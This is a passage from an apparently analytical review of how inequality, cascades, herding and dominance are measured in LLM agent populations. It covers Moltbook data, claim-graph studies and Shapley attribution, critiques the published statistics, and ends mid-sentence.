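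Barnes and colleagues measure inequality by computing the Gini of degree at 100 points in a network's lifetime. To measure movement, they correlate each node's degree at one time with the degree it gains afterwards, and call the result "mobility". They acknowledge that the name is confusing, because a high correlation means that nodes rarely change places. For the four agents after the first round, the correlation is 1 if A leads again and −0.33 if B takes over. Before the last round of the rota, D is the only agent without attention and the only one about to receive any, so the correlation is −1. A Gini of 0.75 therefore describes a fixed leader if the correlation is 1 and a rota if it is negative.

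They applied both measures to 30 networks of other kinds, including citations, messages between students and contacts in a hospital. The Gini coefficient rose over time in 26 of them. Most of the hierarchies were fairly static, but some were more mobile, which surprised the researchers. Links are never removed from their data, so a node's degree can only grow, and a leader loses its place only when another node overtakes it. The correlation they use is also sensitive to extreme values. One giant hub that keeps growing can push it close to 1 even if the order of the other nodes changes every week, so a rank correlation is a useful check.

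### Moltbook's daily leaders

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* reports the combined PageRank of the top 1, 3, 5 and 10 agents on Moltbook, using a network of comments and replies for each day from the launch to 8 February. These totals dropped sharply after the first few days and stayed low, both in the daily networks and in cumulative ones.

The researchers also counted "supernodes" by sorting the agents by PageRank, finding the largest gap between two consecutive scores, and counting every agent above it. The number stayed in single digits, but which agents qualified varied from day to day. The researchers conclude that influence on Moltbook is transient and that no persistent core of leaders exists.

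The fall in the top agents' total is weak evidence for that conclusion because the network grew from 19 agents on 28 January to 205 the next day and 23,262 on 4 February. If all agents had equal scores, the top ten would have held 53 per cent of the total on the first of these days, 4.9 per cent on the second and 0.04 per cent on the last. A steep fall would therefore appear even if inequality had never changed. Price and colleagues similarly note that the density of their daily networks falls automatically as more agents become active.

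Their data cover the same dates and show how misleading raw PageRank scores can be when networks differ in size. The top agent in their comment network, eudaemon_0, has a PageRank of 0.0057, which is 80 times the average in a network of 14,067 agents. An average agent in the 19-agent network of 28 January would have scored 0.053, nine times as much as eudaemon_0. Using the share of PageRank held by the top 1 per cent of agents, or a Gini coefficient, would remove most of the effect of network size, although 19 agents are too few for either to mean much.

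PageRank also divides 15 per cent of the total score evenly among all agents, along with the scores of agents that receive comments but write none. In Price and colleagues' network, at least 37 per cent of the agents never commented on another agent's post. Dividing score evenly lowers the top agents' combined score on every day. The 15 per cent is fixed, so it cannot explain why their combined score fell, but the share held by agents that write no comments can change from day to day and may have contributed.

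The supernode count has a different weakness. Any list of unequal scores has a largest gap, so the rule produces at least one supernode even among a thousand agents with almost identical scores. The paper's caption describes the supernodes as statistically significant, but the rule includes no comparison with chance. In a network with a few high scores and many low ones, the largest gap is nearly always close to the top, so we would expect a single-digit count whether or not a few agents dominate.

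The set of supernodes can also change while the ranking stays the same. Suppose A, B, C and D hold 10, 6, 5 and 2 per cent of the PageRank one day, and 9, 7, 6 and 2 per cent the next. On the first day the largest gap is below A, so A is the only supernode. On the second day the largest gap is below C, so A, B and C are all supernodes.

The evidence of turnover is stronger than these problems suggest, because the rule always counts the top-ranked agent as a supernode. An agent that led every day would have been a supernode every day, and the paper reports that no fixed set of agents kept that position. The amount of turnover is less clear, because the two plots in this analysis show the top agents' total score and the number of supernodes without identifying the agents. The top-ten overlap between each pair of days would measure it directly.

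The comment totals for the whole period also suggest that no small group received most of the attention. The ten most commented-on accounts received under 2 per cent of the 1.8 million comments, though this was still roughly 70 times as many as ten average posters would have received. The nine most active commenters, by contrast, wrote about 40 per cent of the comments. The most commented-on account was again eudaemon_0, but it may not have led throughout the twelve days, because a few very popular posts on a single day could have been enough to put it first.

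*MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset that follows Moltbook over time, reports a somewhat different pattern, in which a small subset of agents repeatedly anchors discussions and returns to the same targets. Both findings could be correct, since an agent can take part regularly in many threads without ever ranking near the top by daily PageRank.

Turnover among accounts could also hide one owner who posts through a different account each day. *MoltGraph* provides some evidence against this. The X handle of Moltbook's creator is linked to 2,328 agents, many of which he made for maintenance and testing, but no other handle is linked to more than 4. This evidence covers only agents linked to a handle, so owners of many unlinked accounts would not appear in it.

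The PageRank study also included 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Of these, 15 received comments, 5 received comments that mentioned a user or post, and one received valid mentions. The study concludes that the agents don't agree on who is influential. But 81 per cent of all posts on the site received comments, compared with a third of these, so the result may reflect how the posts fared in the feed more than what the agents would have answered.

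### The advantage of arriving early

Price and colleagues found a large advantage for early arrivals over the same twelve days. They divided the accounts that had posted into four equal groups by the time of their first post. The earliest quarter received an average of 1,692 upvotes per agent, and the later quarters received 33, 16 and 1.9. The earliest quarter therefore received about 97 per cent of all the upvotes.

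The median agent received 21 upvotes in the earliest group and 1 in the latest, a much smaller gap than the one between the groups' averages. The top 1 per cent of accounts received 97 per cent of all upvotes, so the early group's average mostly reflects a few accounts.

Price and colleagues did not adjust these figures for exposure, the time each account had to collect votes. If votes arrived at a steady rate, the 900-fold gap between the averages would require latecomers to have had about 20 minutes for every twelve days the early agents had. Exposure can't plausibly explain a gap that large. The 21-fold gap between the medians would require about 14 hours for every twelve days, so exposure could explain a good part of the typical latecomer's disadvantage.

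Other explanations are that early accounts had more sophisticated owners, received promotion from the platform or faced less competition. Price and colleagues say they can't separate these from preferential attachment, a feedback loop in which attention attracts more attention.

Some of the vote counts look odd. The largest total for a single post was 886,840, many times the number of accounts found posting or commenting in either study. Most of those votes must have come from accounts that did neither, or from accounts that voted repeatedly. Removing 16 accounts lowers the Gini for upvotes from 0.992 to 0.837. If a fault in the voting system especially affected the first days, part of the early advantage would be an artefact.

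The early-arrival result is compatible with the finding that leaders change daily. If the first four of sixteen agents to arrive took turns leading each day while the other twelve received nothing, the leader would change daily, yet the earliest quarter would hold all the attention. The Moltbook results could fit together in the same way, because the finding about leaders concerns a handful of agents at the top of each day's ranking, while the early-arrival result concerns a group of about 2,500.

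The PageRank analysis uses comments, which have dates, whereas the upvote totals don't record when the votes arrived. Early agents may have collected nearly all their votes in the first few days, and the totals would not show it. The two datasets also overlap only partly. Price and colleagues have 20,040 posts, while the PageRank study has 290,251 for the same dates, even after excluding posts repeated more than 1,000 times.

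With dated comments, a researcher could test directly whether the earliest group's advantage lasts by calculating each arrival group's share of each day's comments. If the earliest group's share held up, the advantage would be lasting, and if it fell quickly, the advantage would be an effect of the launch. Barnes and colleagues describe two models of growth that suggest also checking what happens after a latecomer overtakes an early agent by luck. If attention attracts more attention, the latecomer will probably stay ahead, but if the order of arrival matters in itself, the early agent is likely to regain the lead.

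### A constant Gini in a shrinking field

A steady series of snapshots can also hide growing concentration, if agents keep dropping out. Bartolucci and Bauermann (2026), in *Self-similar Inequality Dynamics in Biased Competition for a Conserved Resource*, model agents that compete for a fixed total. They mention land, market share and attention as things that can be limited in this way. Agents meet in random pairs, and the poorer agent *j* pays the richer agent *i* the amount

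$$\Delta_{ij}=\eta\,(x_i^{\alpha}-x_j^{\alpha})$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the two agents' wealth, η sets the size of the payments, and the positive parameter α sets how strongly wealth helps. No agent can pay more than it has, and an agent that reaches zero cannot return. The agents start with almost equal wealth, differing by about 1 per cent.

In a large population, an agent's holding changes on average at the rate

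$$\dot{x}=\mu\,(x^{\alpha}-x_c^{\alpha})$$

where μ is a constant and $x_c$ is a critical size. Agents above the critical size grow and agents below it shrink. When α is 1, the critical size is simply the average holding of the agents still in the competition. Each time an agent drops out, the same total is divided among fewer agents, so the average rises. An agent that has been growing can then start to shrink because the threshold has overtaken it.

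After a while the distribution becomes self-similar. Holdings keep changing, but the shape of their distribution relative to the critical size stays the same. The Gini among the remaining agents is then constant, and for α = 1 it is exactly 0.5. The Gini among all the original agents keeps rising, because those that dropped out count as zeros. It follows the rule for silent agents, which Bartolucci and Bauermann also derive. The table below applies this rule to 1,000 original agents with α = 1 and adds the effective number of agents in the last column.

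| Agents remaining | Gini among those remaining | Gini among all 1,000 | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 500 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 250 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 50 |

A researcher who computed a weekly Gini over the agents active that week would report 0.5 every time, while nine in ten agents disappeared.

Concentration is faster when the advantage, set by α, is stronger. With α = 1, the gap between the overall Gini and 1 shrinks exponentially. With α = 1/2, it shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*², where *t* is time, and simulations of the individual payments confirmed this rate. When α is greater than 1, the distribution never settles into a fixed shape, and according to the equations, a vanishing fraction of the agents holds everything within a finite time.

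Under the equation for the average agent, ranks also never change, because larger holdings always grow faster or shrink more slowly. Chance meetings allow some overtaking in a simulation, but the rank correlation between windows would still be close to 1 among the remaining agents, even as the holdings of many of them fell toward zero.

Moltbook doesn't match these assumptions. Within twelve days, the number of comments and replies per day rose from 88 to 437,684 and then fell to 96,241. New agents kept arriving, and agents could stop posting without having lost anyone's attention. The model would better fit a closed group of agents that can each read only a limited number of messages, so that attention to one agent reduces attention to another.

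### Inequality from fair bets

Wealth can concentrate even when the rich have no advantage, as it does in the yard-sale model. When two agents meet, each offers to risk a fraction of its wealth. The smaller offer becomes the stake, and a fair coin decides who wins it.

Suppose A and B have 100 each, and each bet is 20 per cent of the poorer one's wealth. A wins the first bet, which makes it 120 to 80. The next stake is 16, so if B wins, A still leads by 104 to 96. After another win for each in the same order, A has 107.8 and B has 92.2. Every bet was fair, but B's wealth shrinks by 4 per cent each time it loses and then wins, because it loses a fifth of a larger sum and wins back a fifth of a smaller one. A stakes a smaller fraction of its wealth than B does, so it is less exposed to bad luck.

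Giordano, Cortés and colleagues (2025) simulated this model with 1,000 agents in *Limiting risk to reduce inequality*. With even odds, the Gini approached 1, meaning that a single agent ended up with everything. Limiting how much agents could risk only delayed this. When the odds modestly favoured the poorer agent, so that a very poor agent won about 60 per cent of its bets against a very rich one, the Gini settled below 1, and a lower limit on risk reduced it further.

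Money from outside the group can also change the Gini. Kejriwal and Luo (2025), in *Modeling Inequality in Complex Networks of Strategic Agents using Iterative Game-Theoretic Transactions*, gave every agent in three real networks a balance of 100 and recorded the Gini after each round of trading between neighbours. An agent that betrayed a cooperating neighbour took up to 3 units from it. If both cooperated, a central bank paid each of them 1 unit, and if both betrayed, each paid the bank 2. The bank could have large and often unwanted effects on inequality, especially when its reserves were unlimited. In an arena such as AITRAP, the platform is a similar outside source of credit because it taxes agents and pays out rewards. Even with a series of Ginis from such a system, researchers would still need a measure of rank or overlap to tell whether the same agents stayed rich.

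The yard-sale model shows that neither a high Gini nor a stable leader proves that the leader is better than the others, although the model doesn't describe attention on Moltbook, where votes and replies aren't stakes that an agent can lose. An agent that pulls far ahead through luck is hard to catch, so it would score highly on every measure of persistence. In a simulation, a researcher can test for luck by running the same group many times from the same start. If a different agent leads in each run, the lead is due to chance, and if the same agent usually leads, the lead is due to something about that agent or its position.

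## Cascades and what sets them off

An index such as the Gini coefficient adds up what each agent sent or received, but it does not show what followed from any one message. A cascade is all the later steps that descend from one initial message or choice. In the exchange about ordering a part, all seven later messages descend from B's opening post, while only A's acknowledgement descends from C's objection. The size of a cascade measures only how much activity a message sets off, so B's cascade is by far the larger even though C's objection decided the order.

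### The claim graph

Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, measured cascades in teams of 8 to 512 agents. All agents in a team had the same LLM, prompt and tools. They worked for 20 steps on tasks from four benchmarks, which covered question answering, reasoning, coding and planning. The researchers tested seven arrangements of who could talk to whom, including a chain, a star and a fully connected network, and gave larger teams more subtasks. With about 400 tasks and five repetitions of each setting, the study had about 98,000 runs.

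The unit of analysis is a claim, which is whatever an agent produces in one step, such as a proposed solution, a correction or an objection. Each claim lists its parents, the earlier claims it builds on or disputes. Arrows from each parent to its children form the claim graph, which has no loops because a claim can refer only to earlier ones. Agents can revise a claim, contradict it, merge several claims into one, or delegate a subtask, which leads to new claims.

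A claim without parents is a root, and a cascade is the set of all claims that share a root. In Venkatesh and Cui's worked example, an agent proposes a line of reasoning (claim 1). Claim 2 revises claim 1, claim 3 contradicts claim 1, and claim 4 revises claim 2. Claim 5 merges claims 2, 3 and 4 into the final answer. The cascade's size is 5. Venkatesh and Cui call the number of events in a cascade its "total cognitive effort", which is also 5 here.

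A merge can join claims that descend from different roots. Each claim takes the root of its earliest ancestor, so a merge of two cascades adds to the size of only one of them.

### Reinforced routing

Venkatesh and Cui propose that agents prefer to work on claims that have already drawn activity. Let $x_i$ be the number of events so far that refer to claim *i*. The probability that an agent picks claim *i* next is

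$$P(i)=\frac{x_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j x_j^{\beta}}$$

This is preferential attachment with an adjustable strength. At β = 0 every claim is equally likely to be picked, and at β = 1 a claim with eight times the activity is eight times as likely. Taken literally, the rule gives a claim with no activity a probability of zero whenever β is positive, so it never picks a new claim. A simulation would have to start each count at 1.

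To estimate β, the researchers divided how often agents picked claims with a given amount of activity by how often they would have if activity made no difference, then measured the slope of this ratio against activity on logarithmic axes. The slope was 0.16 for GPT-4o-mini, the main model, and between 0.07 and 0.15 for three others. At 0.16, a claim with eight times the activity is only 1.4 times as likely to be picked, and one with a hundred times the activity is about twice as likely.

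Such weak reinforcement probably can't produce a few giant cascades by itself. In the standard theory of growing networks, attachment proportional to size gives a power law, and weaker attachment gives a thinner tail. The slope may also reflect something other than popularity, such as difficulty. A claim about a hard part of the task will draw corrections and objections throughout a run, so its past activity will predict its future activity even if agents ignore what others have worked on.

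### The truncated power law

Most cascades stay small and a few grow very large, which is what a heavy-tailed distribution looks like. Venkatesh and Cui describe cascade sizes with a truncated power law:

$$P(X=x)\propto x^{-\alpha}\,e^{-x/x_c}$$

The factor $x^{-\alpha}$ is a power law. The researchers estimate α = 2.22 for whole cascades, so doubling the size makes a cascade about 4.7 times rarer. The factor $e^{-x/x_c}$ changes little for sizes well below the cutoff $x_c$ and makes sizes well above it extremely rare. The researchers attribute the cutoff to limits on the number of agents, the length of a run and the amount of text an agent can read. The formula fitted better than a pure power law or a log-normal distribution, the usual alternative for skewed data.

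They state that α lies between 2 and 3 across tasks, networks, team sizes and models. In that range, a pure power law has a finite average but an infinite variance. Five of the 64 exponents in their breakdown by task and network fall outside the range, four between 1.82 and 1.96 and one at 3.07. These exceptions matter little for the theory, because the cutoff keeps the average and variance finite for any α.

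A bigger problem is that the 64 exponents are too regular. In all 16 rows, the star's exponent is exactly 0.16 below the chain's, the hierarchy's is 0.10 below, and the mesh's is 0.30 below. If each exponent had been fitted separately to its own data, these gaps would vary from row to row, especially since the paper's confidence intervals for the pooled exponents extend 0.04 to 0.08 either side. The values therefore don't look like 64 independent fits, and their agreement is weaker evidence for a general law than it seems.

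The published cutoff also conflicts with the largest cascades. For GPT-4o-mini, the cutoff is 57 and the largest cascade size is 1,320. With this cutoff and α = 2.22, only about one in six million cascades in the fitted tail would exceed 500, so we would expect none among the 123,400 fitted. Yet those cascades have 1,203 different sizes between 8 and 1,320, so at least 710 of these sizes must be above 500. The tail is still heavy, but these parameters do not describe it. One possible explanation is that the fit pools teams of very different sizes, each with its own cutoff.

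### Concentration in larger teams

Venkatesh and Cui find that work becomes more concentrated as teams grow. The table also lists the effective number of agents, which is the number of agents with equal shares of the work that would give the same concentration.

| Agents in the team | Gini coefficient | Effective share of agents | Effective number | Share of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 7 | 17% |
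| 32 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 26 | 21% |
| 128 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 93 | 23% |
| 512 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 328 | 29% |

These figures measure activity, because the researchers counted the claims each agent wrote. The researchers call the most active agents "intellectual elites" and describe their influence as growing, but the figures do not show whose claims other agents built on or whose reasoning reached the final answer. The claim graph would allow a better measure of influence, such as how many claims by other agents descend from a given agent's claims.

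The word "elite" also suggests more concentration than the table shows. A team of 512 agents is as concentrated as one of 328 equal agents, and its Gini of 0.39 is far below the 0.839 that Holtz found for activity on Moltbook. Idle agents may explain part of the rise. If only 80 per cent of the agents wrote anything and the Gini covers all 512, the Gini among the active ones is about 0.24.

Venkatesh and Cui report that concentration also grows among active agents alone, with the top 10 per cent of them holding about 34 per cent of the work in large teams. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where the top 10 per cent of all agents, a larger group, hold only 29 per cent. Another published figure gives the top agent in a team of eight 4 per cent of the work, which is impossible as labelled because the largest of eight shares can't be below 12.5 per cent.

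The agents were identical, so none could lead through greater ability. Position in the network explains some of the concentration, since the top 10 per cent of agents did 17 per cent of the work in chains and 32 per cent in stars. But they also did 32 per cent in fully connected teams, where every agent has the same position. Chance or differences in how much work each subtask needed could explain that figure. Randomly assigning the same number of claims to agents, as one can do with Moltbook posts, would show how much chance explains.

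The largest cascade grew roughly as $N^{0.85}$, where *N* is the number of agents. From 8 to 512 agents, the team grows 64-fold and the largest cascade about 34-fold. If the total work grows in proportion to the team, the largest cascade's share of it falls by nearly half. Venkatesh and Cui note that 0.85 is close to 1/(α − 1) = 0.82, the exponent that extreme-value theory predicts. The prediction assumes a pure power law and a number of cascades proportional to *N*. With a fixed cutoff, the largest cascade would grow only about logarithmically with the number of cascades, so the match requires the cutoff to rise with team size.

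The four models in the study are GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B, all from 2024. Reinforcement and concentration were strongest in the models that solved the most tasks. The top 10 per cent did 25 per cent of the work for GPT-4o-mini and 14 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B. Extending that trend to the much more capable models of 2026 would be a guess.

### A shortage of merges

In the median cascade, 19 per cent of events are merges, and there are 37 merges for every 100 delegations and contradictions. In the largest 1 per cent of cascades, those figures fall to 8 per cent and 10 per 100. Venkatesh and Cui conclude that large cascades open many lines of reasoning and rarely bring them together. They connect this pattern to task failure. Failed runs had more contradictions and fewer merges than successful ones. Tasks succeeded most often at moderate levels of activity, and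 68 per cent of the runs with the most intense activity failed.

Counting merges may overstate the shortage, because one merge can combine many branches. A single merge of eleven claims reduces the number of open branches by ten, as much as ten merges of two claims each. The largest merge in the data combined 33 claims. Hard tasks could also cause both the disagreement and the failure.

The researchers therefore tested a remedy, which they call deficit-triggered integration. For each cascade, the program computes a deficit

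$$\Delta = a\,t^{\,b}-M$$

where *t* is the number of events since the last forced merge and *M* is the number of merges in that time. The constants *a* and *b* come from earlier runs and describe how contradictions usually build up. When the deficit exceeds a threshold, the program collects the latest claim on each open branch, has an LLM combine them into one, and shares the result with the agents working on that cascade. The count then starts again. The threshold is one standard deviation above the average deficit at which earlier cascades ended.

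The relative gain in task success ranged from 2.07 per cent, for questions in a chain, to 12.34 per cent, for planning in the densest networks. GPT-4o-mini's success rate on planning tasks was 0.45 across networks, so a 12.34 per cent gain on that baseline would be less than six percentage points.

The gains were largest where merges were scarcest, which supports the diagnosis. But the remedy also adds LLM calls and gives the agents a shared summary, and either could help even without a deficit. Venkatesh and Cui did try merging at fixed intervals, but they report only its effect on the distribution of cascade sizes. For success rates, they compare the remedy only with no intervention. An experiment with the same number of merges at random times would test whether the timing matters.

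### Cascades of recommendations

A cascade can also spread through a number that every agent sees. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* adapts Music Lab, a 2006 study in which Salganik, Dodds and Watts let people download unfamiliar songs in parallel online markets. It uses 13 populations of agents, with each population running on a single model, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers generated 48 new songs, so that no model could know them from training, and presented them as titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and favourite genres. It picked four titles, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song.

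Each model had 17 worlds. In the independent world, 1,440 agents chose without seeing what others had done. In eight worlds with weak influence, 720 agents in turn saw how often earlier agents in their world had recommended each song. Eight worlds with strong influence were the same, except that the list also put the most recommended songs first.

| Gini coefficient over songs | Independent | Weak influence | Strong influence |
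|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 LLM populations | 0.446 | 0.706 | 0.794 |
| Five reasoning models | 0.528 | 0.657 | 0.722 |
| Eight other models | 0.395 | 0.737 | 0.838 |
| People in Music Lab | 0.187 | 0.340 | 0.498 |

This Gini measures how unequally recommendations are spread over the songs, not how unequally influence is spread over the agents. Every agent picked exactly four songs and could recommend at most four, so their activity was nearly equal by design. The agents differed mainly in their place in the queue.

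The researchers correlated each song's share among the first 30 agents with its share among the 690 that followed. They compared the result with the correlation between a song's popularity and its share in the independent world, their measure of its intrinsic appeal. The early choices were the better predictor for 12 of the 13 models under weak influence and for all 13 under strong influence. For Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the correlation was 0.998 with the first 30 agents and 0.118 with intrinsic appeal. The first 4 per cent of agents had nearly settled the outcome, which the Gini over songs does not show. Computing a Gini over the agents would require rerunning a world once for each agent, with that agent's recommendations changed.

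### Measuring which songs won

The researchers chose Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as a primary measure because the Gini does not reflect which songs are popular, just as a Gini of answers does not reflect which person an agent favours. The populations also differed in inequality before any influence, as the independent column in the table shows, so their Ginis are hard to compare directly.

KL divergence compares a world's shares $p_i$ with the shares $q_i$ in the independent world:

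$$D=\sum_i p_i\,\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets of shares are the same and grows as they move apart. If a song had no recommendations in the independent world, the formula would divide by zero, so the researchers added half a recommendation to every song's count in both worlds. A song that becomes a hit despite having almost no recommendations in the independent world raises the divergence sharply, and the exact increase depends on the added half.

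A large divergence can arise because influence pushes every world towards the same new favourite, or because it amplifies chance differences, so that each world ends up with its own. Unpredictability separates these cases. It is the absolute difference in a song's share between two influence worlds, averaged over all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs. An example with three songs, whose independent shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, shows what each measure adds.

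| Shares in two influence worlds | Average Gini | Average KL divergence | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| both 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| one 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and one 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.4 |
| both 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.17 | 0 |

Strong influence raised the Gini coefficient by about the same amount for LLMs and people (0.348 and 0.311). But the average KL divergence of the LLM populations was about four times the human figure under strong influence and about nine times under weak influence.

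Unpredictability averaged 0.0239 under strong influence and 0.0028 in the independent condition. These numbers are small because they are averages over 48 songs. Multiplying by 48 and halving gives the fraction of recommendations that would have to move to turn one world into another, which is 57 per cent under strong influence and 7 per cent without any. Under strong influence, the results of a single world would therefore reveal little about which songs would do well in the next.

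Among people, later choices partly corrected early accidents. The researchers split each world's sequence of choices in half and correlated popularity in each half with intrinsic appeal. The correlation rose in 15 of the 16 human worlds. For the LLM populations under strong influence, the average change was close to zero. The researchers acknowledge that a world of 720 agents may be too short for a correction to appear.

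The comparison with humans is rough, because people listened to recordings of different songs, chose how many to sample and downloaded songs instead of recommending them. The comparison among models is more reliable, since all 13 did the same task. Models with higher scores on a general capability index diverged less, with a rank correlation of −0.85 under strong influence. In the claim graphs, by contrast, more capable models showed stronger reinforcement. The two results need not conflict, because returning to a busy claim can be useful work on a hard problem, whereas a recommendation count mostly reflects what earlier agents liked.

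### Dividing an extreme event among agents

A researcher may also start from the outcome and ask how much each agent contributed to it. The Shapley value, a method from game theory that also underlies some indices of voting power, divides an outcome among the players who produced it. Each player's share is the average change in the outcome when that player joins, taken over every order in which the players could be added one at a time.

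Suppose two agents both sell, and either sale alone would cause a market crash of size 10. A removal test gives both agents zero, as it would for two agents that raise the same objection. The Shapley value averages over the orders in which the agents could join. Whichever joins first adds 10 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 5. If the crash needs both sales, the removal test gives each agent 10, which adds up to twice the crash. The Shapley value again gives each 5, and Shapley values always add up to the total effect.

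*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to simulations of an economy and a stock market, with 10 agents each, and a social network with 20. The measure of risk is the volatility of inflation in the economy, the volatility of a share index in the stock market, and the variance of the agents' beliefs in the social network. An extreme event occurs when risk passes a threshold set by experts.

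The "players" are individual actions, one per agent per time step. The calculation starts from a run in which a safe action replaces every real one, such as all agents holding their shares in the stock market. It then restores the real actions one by one in random order, rerunning the simulation after each to see how much the risk changed. Trying every order is impossible with hundreds of actions, so the calculation uses a sample of 1,000 orders. In tests with four agents and five time steps, small enough to compute exactly, the approximation was nearly always very close to the exact result. An agent's contribution is the sum of its actions' contributions.

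The reruns replay the restored actions as recorded, so agents don't reconsider when others behave differently. If A's panic selling led B to sell, the calculation credits B's sale to B and gives A no credit for persuading B. The result therefore measures each agent's contribution to the event rather than its influence on other agents. It also depends on the choice of safe action. If the safe action is to hold, an agent that always held its shares gets zero, even if it could have stopped the crash by buying.

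To test the scores, the researchers replaced the highest-scoring actions with safe ones and measured the change in risk. In the stock market with DeepSeek-V3.2, replacing the top three actions lowered risk by 46 per cent, while replacing three at random left it almost unchanged. Across 30 comparisons, their method did best in 24, and a competing method called AgentTracer did better in the other six. In the economy with Qwen-Plus, however, replacing the top three actions raised risk by 32 per cent. Actions can interact, so the sum of their separate scores may not predict the effect of changing several at once.

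### A Gini of contributions

Tang and colleagues then computed the Gini coefficient of the agents' contributions. They used absolute values because some agents reduce the risk and so have negative contributions. Four agents that contribute 10, 10, 1 and 1 have a Gini of 0.41, and so do four that contribute 10, −10, 1 and 1, although in the second case one agent drove the event and another almost prevented it. An operator who restricted the two agents with the largest absolute contributions would then also restrict the one that was reducing the risk.

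The average Gini coefficients across the five LLMs tested were 0.46 to 0.61 in the economy, 0.43 to 0.51 in the stock market and 0.33 to 0.40 in the social network. Tang and colleagues conclude that a small subset of agents typically drives extreme events. But a Gini of 0.4 can also arise when half of the agents share 90 per cent of the total equally, as in the two-tier group.

Comparison with chance further weakens the conclusion for the social network. If the contributions were random draws from a bell curve centred on zero, the Gini of their absolute values would be about 0.39 for 20 contributions and about 0.37 for 10. The social network's values are no higher than that. The economy's values are clearly higher, so the claim has better support there. Each value is an average over only five runs, all of which the researchers selected because an extreme event occurred.

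Large platforms require a version of the method that takes less computation. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026), from the same laboratory, replaces the random orders by gradually increasing every account's recorded activity from zero to its actual level and adding up each account's marginal effect along the way. The researchers applied this to 1.67 million accounts on Bluesky, a social network for people, over two weeks in April 2026. For discussion of one technology topic, the 1 per cent of accounts with the most followers contributed 3.7 per cent of an index of the topic's overall prominence, the next 9 per cent contributed 19.9 per cent, and everyone else contributed 76.4 per cent.

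When the researchers repeated the analysis on 100 accounts drawn from the most visible 5 per cent, the share of the two upper groups rose from 24 to 48 per cent. A random sample of 100 instead understated concentration, giving the top group 0.8 per cent on average. Researchers who study only the best-known accounts on an agent platform would probably overstate concentration in the same way.

The top group's share in the full data is small partly because the index uses the logarithm of the follower count, so an account with a million followers is assigned only three times the reach of one with a hundred. A Gini computed from these contributions would be low even on a platform where a few accounts had nearly all the followers. The researchers also note that a large share does not mean an account caused the discussion.

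## Dominance and control over others

An inequality index stays the same if agents swap values, so it can't show who prevails over whom, whether the winner had the authority to decide, or who was worse off as a result.

Dominance is a stable relation between two agents in which one regularly prevails over the other. Measuring it requires a record of contests, which are occasions when two agents had conflicting goals and one achieved its own. Biologists have kept such records for about a century, since Schjelderup-Ebbe described the pecking orders of captive hens.

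### Measures from the study of animal groups

Landau's linearity index, from 1951, measures how close a group is to a strict ranking, in which every member dominates all those below it. One agent dominates another if it wins most of their contests. If $V_i$ is the number of agents that agent *i* dominates, then

$$h=\frac{12}{n^3-n}\sum_{i}\Big(V_i-\frac{n-1}{2}\Big)^2$$

The index is 1 for a strict ranking and 0 if every agent dominates equally many others.

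David's score rates each agent by its wins and losses and takes the strength of its opponents into account. Let $P_{ij}$ be the proportion of their contests that *i* wins against *j*, $w_i$ the sum of the proportions that *i* wins, and $l_i$ the sum of those it loses. The score is

$$D_i=w_i+\sum_j P_{ij}\,w_j-l_i-\sum_j P_{ji}\,l_j$$

Beating an agent that wins often adds more than beating one that rarely wins, and losing to an agent that loses often costs more.

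Steepness measures the size of the gaps between neighbouring ranks. The researcher rescales David's scores to run from 0 to *n* − 1, by adding *n*(*n* − 1)/2 and dividing by *n*, then plots them in order of rank and fits a straight line. Steepness is the absolute value of the line's slope. It is 0 if all agents win equally often and 1 if each always beats everyone below it. A single slope can miss differences in steepness between parts of the ranking. *A social Network Analysis of the Operations Research/Industrial Engineering Faculty Hiring Network* (2018) applies steepness to departments that hire one another's graduates. In operations research and computer science, the hierarchy was steeper among the top ten departments and otherwise quite flat.

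### A ranking and a near-cycle

Suppose each of four agents disagrees ten times with each of the others. The table gives the number of disagreements each agent won in two invented groups.

| | Strict ranking | Near-cycle |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 8–2 | 10–0 |
| A against C | 8–2 | 10–0 |
| A against D | 8–2 | 4–6 |
| B against C | 8–2 | 8–2 |
| B against D | 8–2 | 10–0 |
| C against D | 8–2 | 10–0 |
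| Total wins of A, B, C, D | 24, 18, 12, 6 | 24, 18, 12, 6 |
| Gini coefficient of wins | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Steepness | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Linearity | 1 | 0.2 |

The groups have the same win totals and therefore the same Gini coefficient, but in the near-cycle A dominates B, B dominates D, and D dominates A. An operator who looked only at total wins might remove D as the least effective agent, even though D is the only one that regularly beats A.

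Steepness doesn't capture the difference either. When every pair has met, an agent's rescaled David's score is exactly $w_i$, because the terms for opponents' strength cancel out. Those terms matter only when some pairs have never met, which would be normal on an open platform. Linearity has the opposite weakness because it ignores margins. If every contest in the strict ranking had ended 6–4, linearity would still be 1, while steepness would fall to 0.2.

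High linearity is also weak evidence in a small group. If coin tosses decided all six relations among four agents, the agents would form a strict ranking 37.5 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore compare the observed value with randomized data. *A framework to evaluate whether to pool or separate behaviors* (2020), a paper on animal groups, uses 1,000 randomizations. It also reports triangle transitivity, which compares orderly groups of three with those that form a cycle and is less affected by pairs that never met. In the near-cycle above, two of the four groups of three are orderly.

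A statistical model can cope with missing pairs by estimating a strength $s_i$ for each agent. The version that Jerdee and Newman (2023) fit in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies* gives the probability that *i* beats *j* as

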